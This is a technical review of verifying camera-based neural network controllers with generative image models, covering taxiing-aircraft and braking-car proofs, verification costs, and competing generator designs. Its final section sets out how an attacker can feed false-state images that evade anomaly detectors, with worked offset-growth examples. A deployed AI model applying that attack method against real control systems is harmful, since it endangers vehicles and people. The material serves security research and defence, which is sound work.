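Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, object that such limits allow far more images than the camera ever produces, which makes the reachable sets needlessly large. To avoid this, they use a generator without latent variables. Their objection and the worry about missing images can both be right, since a generated set can include many images that the camera would never produce and still lack some that it would.

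### Measuring which real images the generator misses

If the generator cannot produce some image that the real camera can, the proof does not cover the controller's response to that image. This is a worse problem than generating unrealistic images, which make the proof harder to complete but do not invalidate a completed proof.

Katz and colleagues therefore measured recall, which is how well the generated images cover the real ones. For each real image x, the metric finds the nearest generated image and records the distance:

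distance(x) = smallest value of ‖x − x̂‖ over all generated images x̂

Checking whether each generated image resembles a real one can miss a fault that appears when each real image is compared with the generated ones. Suppose the paint on the edge lines varies in brightness from 0.2 to 0.8 in real images, but the generator always draws it at 0.5. Every generated image then has a close match among the real ones, so the discriminator has no basis for rejecting any of them. But a real image with paint at 0.2 is 0.3 away from anything the generator can produce. This fault is called mode collapse, and it is common in GANs because their training rewards realistic images more directly than varied ones. In the taxiing work, the recall metric revealed mode collapse that someone looking at generated samples one by one could easily have missed.

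The metric can only test how well the generator covers the images collected. If the simulator never rendered a skid mark, the 10,000 images contain none, and a generator with perfect recall on them could still be unable to produce one.

A generated image can look right and still differ from the simulator's image by more than an attacker needs. Akinwande and colleagues measured the average error of 0.041 by comparing each simulator image with the one generated for the same position and heading, with both latent variables at zero. The figure is a root mean square, so in a typical image at least one pixel is off by 0.041 or more, which exceeds the 0.028 that was enough to drive the aircraft off the taxiway. Choosing the best latent values for each image would reduce the error. The generator's errors are also not aimed at the network's weaknesses, so they probably change the steering much less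 than an attack of the same size.

### Removing the slack from the reachable set

The reachable set that Katz and colleagues computed is larger than the true one, and Cai and colleagues traced the excess to two causes.

The first, one-step, error arises because the original method bounds the steering angle for a whole cell and then combines it with the cell's headings as if any pairing could occur. For example, in a cell where the aircraft is 2.0 to 2.2 metres off the centreline with a heading between 0° and 0.5°, perfect network estimates would give steering angles between −1.85° and −1.48°. The method adds the lowest heading to the lowest steering angle and the highest to the highest, which puts the heading one second later between −1.85° and −0.98°. But an aircraft with a heading of 0.5° never gets a steering angle of −1.48°, because the controller steers harder at that heading, at −1.70°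 or beyond. The true range for the later heading is −1.63° to −1.20°, about half as wide.

Multi-step error comes from rounding each box of next states out to whole cells. If a box touches only the corner of a cell, the next step starts from the entire cell.

Cai and colleagues reduced one-step error by composition, treating the generator, the controller and the plant equations as one function from the current state to the next. This keeps heading and steering angle linked throughout the calculation. They first added the plant equations to the network as an extra layer and gave the whole to α,β-CROWN, but this failed because its early, loose bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. They then switched to nnenum, a verification program that records how each piece of the output depends on the input. They replaced the sine and tangent with straight-line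 approximations and added a margin for the largest possible error.

Unrolling reduces multi-step error by chaining two control periods into one larger calculation. The method then computes where the aircraft could be after two seconds without rounding to whole cells after the first second.

From a single starting cell, the original method finds 55 cells reachable after two seconds. Composition reduces this to 40, and adding unrolling reduces it to 25. The settled set near the centreline shrinks from 661 cells (about 4% of the grid) to 383 with composition and 240 (1.5%) with both. The aircraft, the network and the generator are the same in all three calculations, so the 421 cells that disappear were never reachable. With the original method, the set took 22 seconds of simulated time to settle here, slightly longer than in the work of Katz and colleagues, possibly because the two studies used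 different tests for when the set has stopped changing.

The tighter bounds matter most when a proof is close to failing. Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, which cuts the number of cells to a quarter. Neither the original method nor composition alone could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, but unrolling two periods could. With a less thoroughly trained controller, which returns to the centreline more slowly, the original method failed again, while both improved methods proved the controller safe on every generated image.

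The improvement takes much more computing time. Composition took about 51 hours for the whole grid, while unrolling two periods took 3,955 hours, or more than five months on one machine. Each extra period adds another copy of the joined network and two more latent variables.

Rounding also makes it harder to verify a controller that steers more often. Frequent corrections normally improve control, but each one adds another rounding step. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) applied a modified version of the original method to the same taxiing system at several rates. The modified method verified 90% of the cells with one command per second, 76% with ten, and none with a hundred.

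The paper's own method assumes continuous steering. In each small region of states, it replaces the joined network with a linear formula plus a margin of error. It verified 84% of the cells, but for about 80% of the cells, the available programs could neither confirm nor refute that the margin was large enough. In a few cells, the network exceeded the margin by about 5%. The 84% is therefore an estimate of what the method could prove, and the proof is incomplete.

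### Why the same network passes the proof and fails the stress test

Julian and colleagues found pixel changes of at most 0.028 that make this perception network steer the aircraft off the pavement. Katz and colleagues proved that the same network keeps the aircraft on the pavement for every image their generator can make, except for the starting states where their analysis was inconclusive. The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of images.

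The three-pixel controller from the first section shows how this can happen. Its weights are (2, −3, 1), and it steers right when the output is positive. For the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) the output is 0.4. Suppose that a generator with one latent variable z produces the images

(0.5 + z, 0.4 + z, 0.6 + z), with z between −0.4 and 0.4

These are the same scene in brighter or dimmer light. The output is 0.4 + (2 − 3 + 1)z, which is 0.4 for every z. This proves that the controller steers right on every generated image, from nearly black to nearly white. The attack from the first section still makes the controller steer left by moving each pixel by only 0.1, which changes the image to (0.4, 0.5, 0.5). The generator cannot make that image because it can only move all three pixels together.

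In the taxiing system also, the noise ball, which is the set of images within the pixel budget of a given image, and the generator's range each include images that the other lacks. At a fixed position and heading, the generator has two latent variables, so its images form a two-dimensional sheet in a space of 128 pixel values. Pixel noise can move an image in more than a hundred independent directions, and nearly all of them lead off the sheet. The generator's range therefore cannot contain a noise ball, however small the budget. The noise ball doesn't contain the generator's range either, because when a dash of the centreline moves, some pixels change from the shade of paint to the shade of pavement, which is far more than the budget of 0.028.

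The two studies also differ in how the aircraft moves and steers.

| | Julian and colleagues | Katz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted images | simulator images with each pixel changed by at most the budget | generated images with two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8 |
| Motion of the aircraft | X-Plane 11 flight simulator | two equations |
| Control law | rudder: r = 0.015d + 0.008θ | steering angle: φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂ |
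| Starting states | one position for the tree search | every cell of a grid |
| Result | leaves the taxiway at a budget of 0.028 | stays on the runway, except in inconclusive cells near the edges |

The two control laws give position and heading similar relative weights, with one degree of heading counting as much as 0.53 metres of distance in the rudder law and 0.59 metres in the steering law. The difference in how the aircraft moves probably matters more. The swinging attacks from the stress test require the aircraft to overshoot, and it barely overshoots under the two equations. By the same small-angle calculation as before, an attacker who reversed a 4-metre error at the right moment would gain almost nothing over one who held it constant. The attack that succeeds at 0.028 in the flight simulator might therefore fail in the two-equation model that Katz and colleagues used, even with the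 same perturbed images. Nobody appears to have tested this. A proof for the two equations also does not carry over to the flight simulator, even for generated images.

### Generated images with pixel noise added

Katz and colleagues left one obvious extension to later work, which is to allow both kinds of change at once. The permitted images would be

G(p, θ, z) + δ, with each latent variable between −0.8 and 0.8 and each pixel of δ at most ε

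where G is the generator. This set surrounds the sheet of generated images with a layer of thickness ε. It would cover an attacker who adds noise under any of the conditions that the generator can draw, and it could also make up for the generator's own errors. If every real image lies within ε of a generated image for the same position and heading, then a proof for the thicker set covers the real images too. The recall metric, measured by the largest difference in any pixel, would give the necessary ε for the images that someone has collected.

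Later studies come close to this combination but don't reach it. Parameshwaran and Wang brightened, darkened or motion-blurred driving images, built sets of latent codes from them, and checked their controller on those sets. This adds realistic variation but not arbitrary pixel patterns. Akinwande and colleagues likewise take all their variation from latent variables. The taxiing test in *SAVER* used the same steering law as Katz and colleagues and added pixel noise, but the noise was random, the images came from the simulator, and the result was a probability estimated from 381 runs.

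*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) takes a different approach. It bounds each pixel's value as objects in the scene move or turn, then carries those bounds through the controller and the plant to future states. These bounds usually leave some room around the true pixel values, so a proof built on them also covers a little noise. How much noise it covers depends on how loose the bounds are.

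A combined proof for the taxiing aircraft would be difficult. The generator had reduced the network to four inputs, and the noise adds 128 more. The necessary ε may also be too large for this controller. With the latent variables at zero, a typical simulator image differs from its generated counterpart by more than 0.028 in at least one pixel, and changes of 0.028 are enough to make the controller fail in the flight simulator. Unless better latent values close most of that gap, the proof would need a more accurate generator or a controller that withstands larger changes.

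## Automatic braking and the choice of generative model

The generator in the taxiing proof only had to produce images of 128 grey pixels that show little besides pavement and paint. Road scenes contain much more, and a generator that reproduces them well is often too large or complex for a verification program to analyse. Cai and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied composition and unrolling to a second system, a simulated car that must brake for a stopped vehicle. Later researchers disagree about what should replace the camera in such a proof, especially about whether the generator should have latent variables.

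### The braking system

The state consists of the distance d to the stopped vehicle, from 0 to 60 metres, and the car's speed v, from 0 to 30 metres per second. Twenty times a second, a perception network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A second network takes this estimate and the true speed, and outputs a braking command u between 0 (brake off) and 1 (full braking). A false image can therefore mislead the controller about the distance but not about the speed. The car moves according to two equations:

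d(k+1) = d(k) − v(k) · Δt

v(k+1) = v(k) − (2.53 + 5.40 · u(k)) · Δt

with Δt = 0.05 seconds. Even with the brake off, the car slows by 2.53 m/s², and full braking raises this to 7.93 m/s². The property to prove is that the car stops before d reaches zero.

The system comes from earlier research on anomaly detectors. For the proof, Cai and colleagues divided the state space into 100 by 100 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. They replaced the camera with a GAN that takes the distance and four latent variables as inputs.

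### Where the image can change the outcome

In 31.5% of this state space, the car cannot stop before it reaches the obstacle, whatever the camera shows. This figure comes from the following calculation, not from any of the studies. Under full braking, a car at speed v stops in v²/(2 × 7.93) = v²/15.86 metres. At 20 metres per second that is 25 metres, so a car any closer hits the obstacle even if its controller interprets every image correctly. On a chart of distance against speed, the area under this curve is 30³/(3 × 15.86), or about 567, out of a total of 60 × 30 = 1,800.

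With the brake off, a car moving at v metres per second stops in v²/5.06 metres, which is about 20 metres at 10 metres per second. A car with more room than this stopping distance is safe even if its controller never brakes. Such states make up nearly 39% of the state space, so the images matter only in the remaining 30%.

The same calculation can be done for each cell, accounting for the 0.05-second steps. About 3,320 of the 10,000 cells contain at least one state from which full braking cannot keep the car safe. About 3,776 are safe in every state even with the brake off. In the other 2,900 or so, safety depends on how the network responds to the image.

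### Why a slower controller was easier to verify

Cai and colleagues first ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each cell and found at least one collision in 3,463 cells. Of the rest, they proved 2,669 safe and left 3,868 undecided.

The difficulty was again multi-step error, caused by rounding boxes out to whole cells. In the cell farthest from danger, the car is 59.4 to 60 metres away and moving at 0.3 metres per second or less. A real car in that cell stops within 3 centimetres. In one step it can move 1.5 centimetres, which is enough to touch the next cell, so the method marks that whole cell as reachable, down to 58.8 metres. With the brake off, the speed drops by only 0.13 metres per second, less than the range of speeds a cell covers, and rounding puts it back up to 0.3. After about a hundred such steps, the marked cells extend to the obstacle, 60 metres from where the almost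 motionless car began. With one step per calculation, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe.

Unrolling several steps into one calculation makes rounding less frequent, and so does a slower controller. The results for the grey-image system at three control rates, sorted by the time between roundings, follow a clear pattern:

| Time between roundings | Commands per second | Steps per calculation | Cells proved safe |
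|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 | 2 | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 | 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 | 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 | 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 | 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 | 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 | 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 | 3 | 6,035 |

The number of proved cells depends almost entirely on the time between roundings. It jumps between 0.10 and 0.15 seconds because of how much a car slows with the brake off. The car's speed drops by 0.25 metres per second in 0.10 seconds and by 0.38 in 0.15 seconds. Only the larger drop exceeds the height of a cell and so always moves the car down to a slower cell.

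Slower control made the car slightly less safe. In simulation, the car collided in 3,521 cells at ten commands per second and in 3,617 at five. The number of undecided cells fell to 740 and 348, respectively, but the proofs obtained at these rates apply only to the slower controllers.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, returned to the 3,868 undecided cells of the 20-command controller. They settled 1,105 by showing that the car would stop in time without braking. Their analysis of the network settled only 11 more.

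Their count also helps show what the earlier proofs covered. If 3,776 cells are safe with the brake off and 1,105 of those were undecided, Cai and colleagues must have already proved the other 2,671 safe. They had proved only 2,669 cells safe, but rounding in the constants could explain the difference of two. At 20 commands per second, the earlier method therefore apparently proved safety only in cells where the image doesn't matter. At ten commands per second, it proved 5,739 cells safe, so about 2,000 of those proofs must have relied on the network braking.

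### The height of the sun as a latent variable

Later in September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues decided every remaining cell of the grey-image system using its existing GAN. For colour images, they built a new kind of generator, which they call a stochastic world model. Its latent variables are physical quantities with known ranges. The colour version has one, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0° (on the horizon) to 90° (directly overhead).

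The generator first turns the state into a coarse grid of 4 by 4 positions with 32 channels, each of which holds one number per position. Three further layers double the resolution until it reaches 32 by 32. The latent variable z enters only near the end, by rescaling and shifting each channel h:

h′ = (1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z)

Here γ and β are linear functions of z that the generator learns in training. If a low sun gives γ = −0.5 and β = 0.05 in some channel, a bright spot of 0.8 becomes 0.45 and a dark spot of 0.2 becomes 0.15, so the contrast halves. The same γ and β apply at every position in the channel, so edges stay where they were. The sun therefore changes the appearance of the scene but not its layout, which the state determines. Real shadows also move and lengthen as the sun sinks. A generator of this design can fade a shadow in or out but probably cannot move it accurately.

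Akinwande and colleagues chose these operations partly because existing verification programs can bound them. They avoided a common type of layer that divides by a quantity computed from the input, because the programs can bound that division only loosely. The only awkward operation is the product of γ(z) and h, since both factors vary. The program bounds this product above and below with planes, a standard approximation.

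They recorded 240 approaches to the obstacle in the driving simulator CARLA, which gave 13,056 training images. The sun's height was fixed during each run but varied between runs. The training loss was the average pixel error plus a penalty for low structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. The generator has about 29,000 weights and trains in half a minute on one graphics processor.

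### How closely the generators match the simulator

Akinwande and colleagues then compared generators on images that their own models had not seen in training. They also built world models for the taxiing aircraft. The error in this table is the root mean square over all pixels, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Generator | Weights | Error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | original GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
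| Taxiing | distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | world model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | world model | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | world model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

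The world models outperform the GANs on both measures for each system. The smallest taxiing model does this with about a fifth as many weights as the distilled GAN, and the colour braking model with less than a hundredth as many as its GAN. In the braking scenes, the GANs roughly match the overall brightness but don't reproduce the shapes.

However, the comparison favours the world models in some respects. Their training directly rewarded a high SSIM. The colour model also received the true height of the sun for each test image, while the GANs' latent variables stayed at the middle of their range because nobody knows which values correspond to which lighting. The braking GANs' training images are not public, so they may have learned from somewhat different scenes.

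Even the best braking generator has an error of 0.118, or about 30 brightness levels out of 255. That is more than four times the pixel change that was enough to steer the taxiing aircraft off the pavement. The braking network may be less sensitive, and the generator's errors are not chosen to make it fail, but a proof about the generated images does not prove the same thing about the simulator, let alone a real camera.

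### Deciding every cell

Akinwande and colleagues first applied the analysis that required the least computation, then applied further analyses only to the cells it left unresolved. The order and results for the grey-image system with the original GAN were as follows.

1. Falsification simulates thousands of random starting states and latent values in each cell, then searches more closely around promising ones. It found collisions in 3,464 cells, one more than before.
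2. Forward analysis computes a box around all the states that the car could reach, one step at a time. It does not round the box out to grid cells. The cell is safe if the highest possible speed falls to zero while the lowest possible distance is still positive. This proved 2,208 cells.
3. Refinement adjusts the straight lines that bound each ReLU and splits a cell into as many as 36 pieces, or 144 in three difficult cases. It added 551 cells.
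4. Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps into one calculation. It added 3 cells.
5. Backward analysis checks the forward box at an intermediate step against the states that could lead to a collision. This added 3,774 cells.

In total, 6,536 cells are safe, 3,464 are falsified and none is undecided. The work took 1,043 GPU hours, nearly all of it on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided.

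The falsified cells make up 34.6% of the grid. By the earlier count, about 3,320 of them contain a state from which even full braking cannot prevent a collision, however well the controller reads the images. In the remaining 144 or so, better perception or a better braking decision could have prevented every collision. The 3,774 cells proved safe by backward analysis match almost exactly the 3,776 that are safe with the brake off, so the other 2,762 proofs depend on the controller. The controller is safe in about 95% of the roughly 2,900 cells where the image matters.

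This proof covers very little variation in the images, probably little more than a single image at each distance. The GAN is designed to draw each of its four latent variables from a standard normal distribution, but the proof covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. The chance that all four draws fall in that range is about four in a billion.

The colour-image result covers the full range of sun heights but is less complete. After 550 hours, Akinwande and colleagues had proved 4,677 cells safe and falsified 3,498, deciding just over 80% of the grid. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 hours in total. The 80% figure makes the result look better than it is, because it includes the cells that physics alone can settle. If all the undecided cells lie where the image matters, as seems likely, they make up more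 than 60% of that region.

As in the taxiing proof, the latent variable may change freely at every step, so the proof covers even cases where the sun jumps from the horizon to the zenith in a twentieth of a second. However, the programs use ordinary floating-point numbers, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their bounds account for every rounding error.

### Networks with attention

The colour result also depends on a change to the controller. The original colour system estimates distances with an attention network, in which each part of the image affects how the network weighs the other parts. An attention layer multiplies quantities that all vary with the image, and existing programs bound such products poorly. Akinwande and colleagues therefore replaced the attention network with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image.

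They measured the difference by giving each of three perception networks about ten hours on the same colour generator.

| Perception network | Weights | Average distance error | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.38 m | 120 |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 0.38 m | 55 |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 0.17 m | 10 |

The attention network yielded fewer than half as many proofs at about the same size and accuracy. The largest network estimates distances more than twice as accurately but was by far the hardest to verify, so an engineer who chooses a controller because it is easier to verify may end up with one that estimates them less accurately.

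Attention layers in the generator also make verification harder. The original colour GAN contains them, and at 20 commands per second the combined problem did not fit in the graphics processor's 80 gigabytes of memory. Cai and colleagues had verified the attention-based system only at ten commands per second, where they proved 5,707 cells safe in about 3,600 hours and left 7.8% of the grid undecided.

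### The case for one image per state

In a December 2025 paper, since revised, Geng and colleagues take the opposite approach and remove the latent variables. They argue that because these variables have no physical meaning, a cautious engineer must give them a wide range, and the extra variation in the images then spreads through the controller and grows with each step. Their deterministic world model produces exactly one image for each state.

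A network with so few inputs cannot reproduce every detail of a scene, so Geng and colleagues train it to get the important pixels right. They slide a blank patch across each training image and record how much the controller's command changes at each position. Averaging these changes over all the patches that cover a pixel, then rescaling, gives the pixel a saliency score ψ between 0 and 1. The first part of the training loss is a weighted squared error,

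L_rec = average of w · (Î − I)², with w = w_low + (w_high − w_low) · ψ

where I is the real image, Î is the generated one, and w_low and w_high are the weights for the least and most important pixels. A mistake in the outline of the vehicle ahead thus costs more than the same mistake in the sky. The second part, the control-consistency loss, compares what the controller C does with the two images:

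L_ctrl = (C(Î) − C(I))²

The total loss is L_rec + λ · L_ctrl, with λ = 0.1 in the main experiments. L_ctrl matters most when a picture can look right and still produce the wrong command. Adding it cut the average command error from 0.248 to 0.018 on MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. When λ was as high as 100, the commands stayed accurate but the pictures became much worse, and Geng and colleagues note that the model then fits the controller instead of the camera.

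They compared this model with a GAN on four simulated systems, including a braking car they designed. For each starting box, they computed the range of possible safety margins, meaning how far the system could be from breaking its requirement. The ranges were 1.9 to 69 times narrower with the deterministic model. For the braking car, the average width fell from 1.83 to 0.48. On average, the generator and controller together accounted for 67% to 78% of the excess size of the reachable sets, and the equations of motion accounted for the rest. This supports their view that how much a program can prove depends largely on the model of the camera.

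Any proof becomes easier when the set of permitted images shrinks, so a narrow range does not by itself show that the model is good. Geng and colleagues therefore also checked accuracy. Their model's images were closer to the real ones than the GAN's on all four systems, with a mean squared error 3.2 to 16.6 times lower. For the braking car, however, the simulated paths were only slightly more accurate, deviating from those of the original system by 4.45% of the state range, compared with 5.26% for the GAN.

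### What a single image leaves out

Akinwande and colleagues object that a deterministic model leaves out the variation that makes these controllers hard to verify. An invented example shows how this could invalidate a guarantee. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 25 metres from an obstacle. Its controller holds the brake at 0.8 when the sun is high, but only at 0.2 when the sun is low and causes glare. A deterministic model trained on equal numbers of both images to minimise squared error in the brake command tends towards an image that produces the average command, 0.5. At that setting, the car slows by 5.23 m/s² and stops in 21.5 metres, so the safety proof succeeds. In low sun, the real car slows by only 3.61 m/s² and hits the obstacle, because it needs 31 metres to stop.

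A generative model with a latent variable for the sun's angle would include both images and expose the failure. The engineer would also know what the proof covers, since a range of 0° to 90° describes real conditions. The colour model still leaves out rain, fog and dirt on the lens, but this is clear from its single latent variable.

The two groups also disagree about whether to tune the model to the controller. Geng and colleagues train theirs to reproduce one particular controller's behaviour, so they would need to retrain it whenever the controller changes. Akinwande and colleagues fit theirs to the images alone.

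For a camera in a fixed, well-lit setting, one image per state may be accurate enough, and the proof takes much less computation. On a public road, the objection to using one image per state seems decisive, because the view from the same distance changes from hour to hour. Geng and colleagues say that their model may struggle with large lighting changes and cluttered backgrounds. When their laboratory, Safe Autonomous Systems, announced the first version of the paper in *New preprint*, it said that guarantees had carried over to the real image-based system. The revised paper limits its guarantees to the model and leaves that transfer to future work.

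### Checking one frame at a time

Parameshwaran and Wang had their generator learn from altered photographs how images vary, rather than specifying the variations in advance. They trained a variational autoencoder on simulated driving images of 80 by 64 pixels, each of which it compresses to a code of eight numbers. To check right turns, for example, they collected the codes of images that call for a right turn and enclosed them in a convex shape, one without dents or holes. They then connected the decoder to the steering network and used α,β-CROWN to test whether every code in the shape leads to a right turn.

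Parameshwaran and Wang ran five such checks on each of two steering networks. Two checks concerned only the direction of the turn, and three required the command to stay within a given range, such as 0.1 to 0.4. Both networks passed all five on unaltered images. Parameshwaran and Wang then trained new autoencoders on images with altered brightness or added motion blur. The smaller network, NvidiaNet, failed the check for commands between 0.1 and 0.4 when brightness varied by 20% either way, and again under moderate blur. The larger one, ResNet18, passed every check at all levels of blur and at brightness changes of up to 40%, but failed two at 50%, including one on the direction of the turn. The method also allows for rotated and shifted images, but the published results cover only brightness and blur.

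Each successful check took less than two seconds, and most took less than one. Checks on the pixels themselves took about seven to eleven times as long, because the program had to handle 5,120 inputs instead of eight.

The shape that encloses the codes may leave out many ordinary images. Parameshwaran and Wang build it from codes within two standard deviations of the average. In one dimension, that range would include 95% of a bell curve. In eight dimensions, it includes only about one in seven codes, if the codes form a round bell curve and the limit applies to the straight-line distance. Parameshwaran and Wang enlarge the shape slightly to allow for unusual cases, but do not measure how many real images it then contains.

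The checks also don't account for the car's motion. A network that gives a barely positive steering command at every sharp right-hand bend passes the direction check in each frame and still drives off the road. The range checks are stricter, but a command of 0.1 where the bend requires 0.4 would pass those too, and several such errors in a row could take the car out of its lane. Parameshwaran and Wang plan to combine their method with a model of the car's motion in later work.

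## False images that match a false state, and why unstable systems are most exposed

In the taxiing and braking proofs, a generative model supplies an image that matches the machine's true state. An attacker can use the same kind of model to supply an ordinary-looking image that matches a false state. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) analyses when this attack, with no limit on how far the pixels may change, can drive a machine out of its safe region without being caught by an anomaly detector, a monitor that raises an alarm when sensor data look unlike normal operation. The paper's conditions are easiest to meet for machines whose state diverges quickly without control, and for controllers that work well.

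### Replacing the image instead of perturbing it

A pixel budget makes sense when the attacker needs the altered image to pass for the original. An attacker who has installed false camera firmware, or who intercepts the data between camera and controller, can replace the whole frame. This attacker can still be caught if the sequence of frames doesn't fit the way the machine moves. If a perturbation shifts the network's estimate of a taxiing aircraft's position 4 metres sideways in one second, a monitor that knows the aircraft's speed can easily reject the estimate.

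A false-state image may differ from the true one in nearly every pixel, yet it is a normal view from a different state. The attacker doesn't need the network's weights, because the attack works when the network interprets the image correctly. Training the network to ignore pixel noise therefore offers no protection. The proof by Katz and colleagues doesn't cover this attack either, because it assumes that every generated image matches the aircraft's true position and heading. If an aircraft is at the edge of the runway and its controller receives a generated view from the middle, the proof doesn't apply, even though their generator can produce that image.

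Khazraei and colleagues describe the plant and the camera with two equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + B · u(t) + w(t)

z(t) = G(x(t))

Here x is the state, u is the command and w is a random disturbance. The function f describes how the machine moves without a command, and B describes how strongly the command acts on it. The generative model G turns the state into an image z, and the attacker needs a way to produce such images. Other sensors measure parts of the state directly, with random noise. A perception network estimates part of the state from z, and its error stays below a known limit near the operating point, the state the controller tries to maintain.

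The attacker replaces the true image with G(x(t) − s(t)), where s is an offset the attacker chooses, and shifts the other sensors' readings to match. The controller then responds to the false state x − s. The attacker must still decide how s should change over time.

### An offset that grows with the plant

A made-up machine with one state variable shows what the choice involves. It follows

x(t+1) = 1.1 · x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −0.3 × the displayed state

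Without control, any deviation from zero grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step. When the controller receives true images, this factor falls to 0.8, so deviations shrink toward zero.

As on the taxiway, a constant error e in the displayed state only moves the resting point, here to −1.5e. To reach x = −1, the attacker needs an error of 0.67 from the first frame on. The displayed state then settles at −0.5e instead of zero. From there, the controller's equations predict a next reading of −0.4e, but the reading stays at −0.5e, and this mismatch recurs at every step.

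Now suppose that the attacker displays x − s, where s starts at 0.01 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. Subtracting the new offset from the new state gives

x(t+1) − s(t+1) = 1.1 · (x(t) − s(t)) − 0.3 · (x(t) − s(t)) = 0.8 · (x(t) − s(t))

The displayed state follows the same rule as the machine in normal operation. If the machine starts at zero, the displayed state jumps to −0.01 and fades back. The true state is the displayed state plus s, so it grows with s and passes 1 at step 49. The controller responds correctly to every image but never corrects the real deviation.

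The number of steps depends on the plant's own growth factor. In this table, the controller's strength varies so that deviations always shrink by a fifth per step when the images are true.

| Growth factor without control | Steps until the true state passes 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | never (the offset fades) |
| 1.0 | never (the offset stays at 0.01) |
| 1.01 | 463 |
| 1.1 | 49 |
| 1.5 | 12 |

An attacker could still make the offset grow on a plant whose own factor is 0.9, but the displayed state would no longer look normal. With the original control law and an offset growing by a factor of 1.1 per step, the displayed state reaches −0.4 by the time the offset reaches 1, and the next reading differs from its predicted value by 0.2.

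### Stealth against every possible detector

A detector takes all the readings so far and either raises an alarm or does not. Its detection rate is the chance of an alarm under attack, and its false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm in normal operation. Khazraei and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate, which means that no detector does better than random guessing. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ε.

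To cover detectors that nobody has built yet, they use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test between two hypotheses. The test compares how probable the data are under each. Let p be the probability density of the readings in normal operation and q the density under attack. The best detector's advantage is then the total variation distance,

TV = ½ ∫ |q(y) − p(y)| dy

This is hard to compute for thousands of linked readings. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is easier, because the contributions of successive steps add up:

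KL = ∫ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) ) dy, and TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

An attack is therefore ε-stealthy if its KL divergence never exceeds log(1/(1 − ε²)). For an advantage of at most 0.1, the limit is about 0.01. The limit applies to the whole run. Some earlier definitions of stealth allowed the divergence to grow at a slow, constant rate, so a detector that ran long enough would have enough evidence to identify the attack.

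In the one-variable example, suppose that a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1 acts at every step, and that the detector receives the displayed state exactly. The first false frame shifts that state by 0.01, a tenth of a standard deviation. The KL divergence is 0.01²/(2 × 0.1²) = 0.005, which limits the detector's advantage to 0.07. The exact advantage is 0.04. Every later step follows the normal rule, so waiting longer doesn't increase it. With a starting offset of 0.001, the advantage falls to 0.004, but the true state takes 73 steps to pass 1 instead of 49.

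The disturbance hides the first jump. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) points out that in a system without noise, a detector could in theory spot even the smallest change to a reading.

### With and without an estimate of the true state

For a general plant, Khazraei and colleagues give two rules for updating the offset. Strategy I uses an estimate x̂ of the true state:

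s(t+1) = f(x̂(t)) − f(x̂(t) − s(t))

This is the distance between where the real machine would go and where the false one would go. The attacker can obtain x̂ from the true sensor data before replacing them. Strategy II needs only the equations of the plant:

s(t+1) = f(s(t))

In a linear plant, where f multiplies the state by a fixed matrix A, both rules give s(t+1) = A · s(t), so the attacker can compute the whole sequence of offsets in advance. In a nonlinear plant, the rules agree exactly only when the displayed state is at the operating point. Strategy II therefore works best against a controller that keeps the machine close to that point. The strategy's errors can grow as the true state moves away from the operating point, so the attacker may have to choose between more damage and better concealment.

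Khazraei and Pajic show that an attack can become easier to detect when the attacker's equations are too simple. They attacked a simulated cart that balances a pole, using a linear approximation that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. When the pole had tilted by about 23 degrees, the detector raised alarms almost ten times as often as in normal operation.

### Why instability and good control both help the attacker

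Khazraei and colleagues prove that an attack of this kind exists if a set of conditions holds. With true images and no disturbances, the controller must bring the machine back to its operating point exponentially fast. Without control, some starting offset must grow without limit. For Strategy I, the error in the attacker's estimate must be small enough. Finally, the plant and the controller must not be too nonlinear for the speed at which the controller corrects deviations:

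L₁ + L₃ · ‖B‖ < c₃/c₄

The first term on the left measures how much the plant's response varies over the states that matter, and the second does the same for the controller. Both terms are zero when the plant and controller are linear. The constants on the right come from a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the machine settles. A larger c₃ means the machine settles faster.

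An unstable plant is dangerous because the attack does harm only if the offset grows. Faster growth also leaves less time for an unusual disturbance to upset the attacker's calculation.

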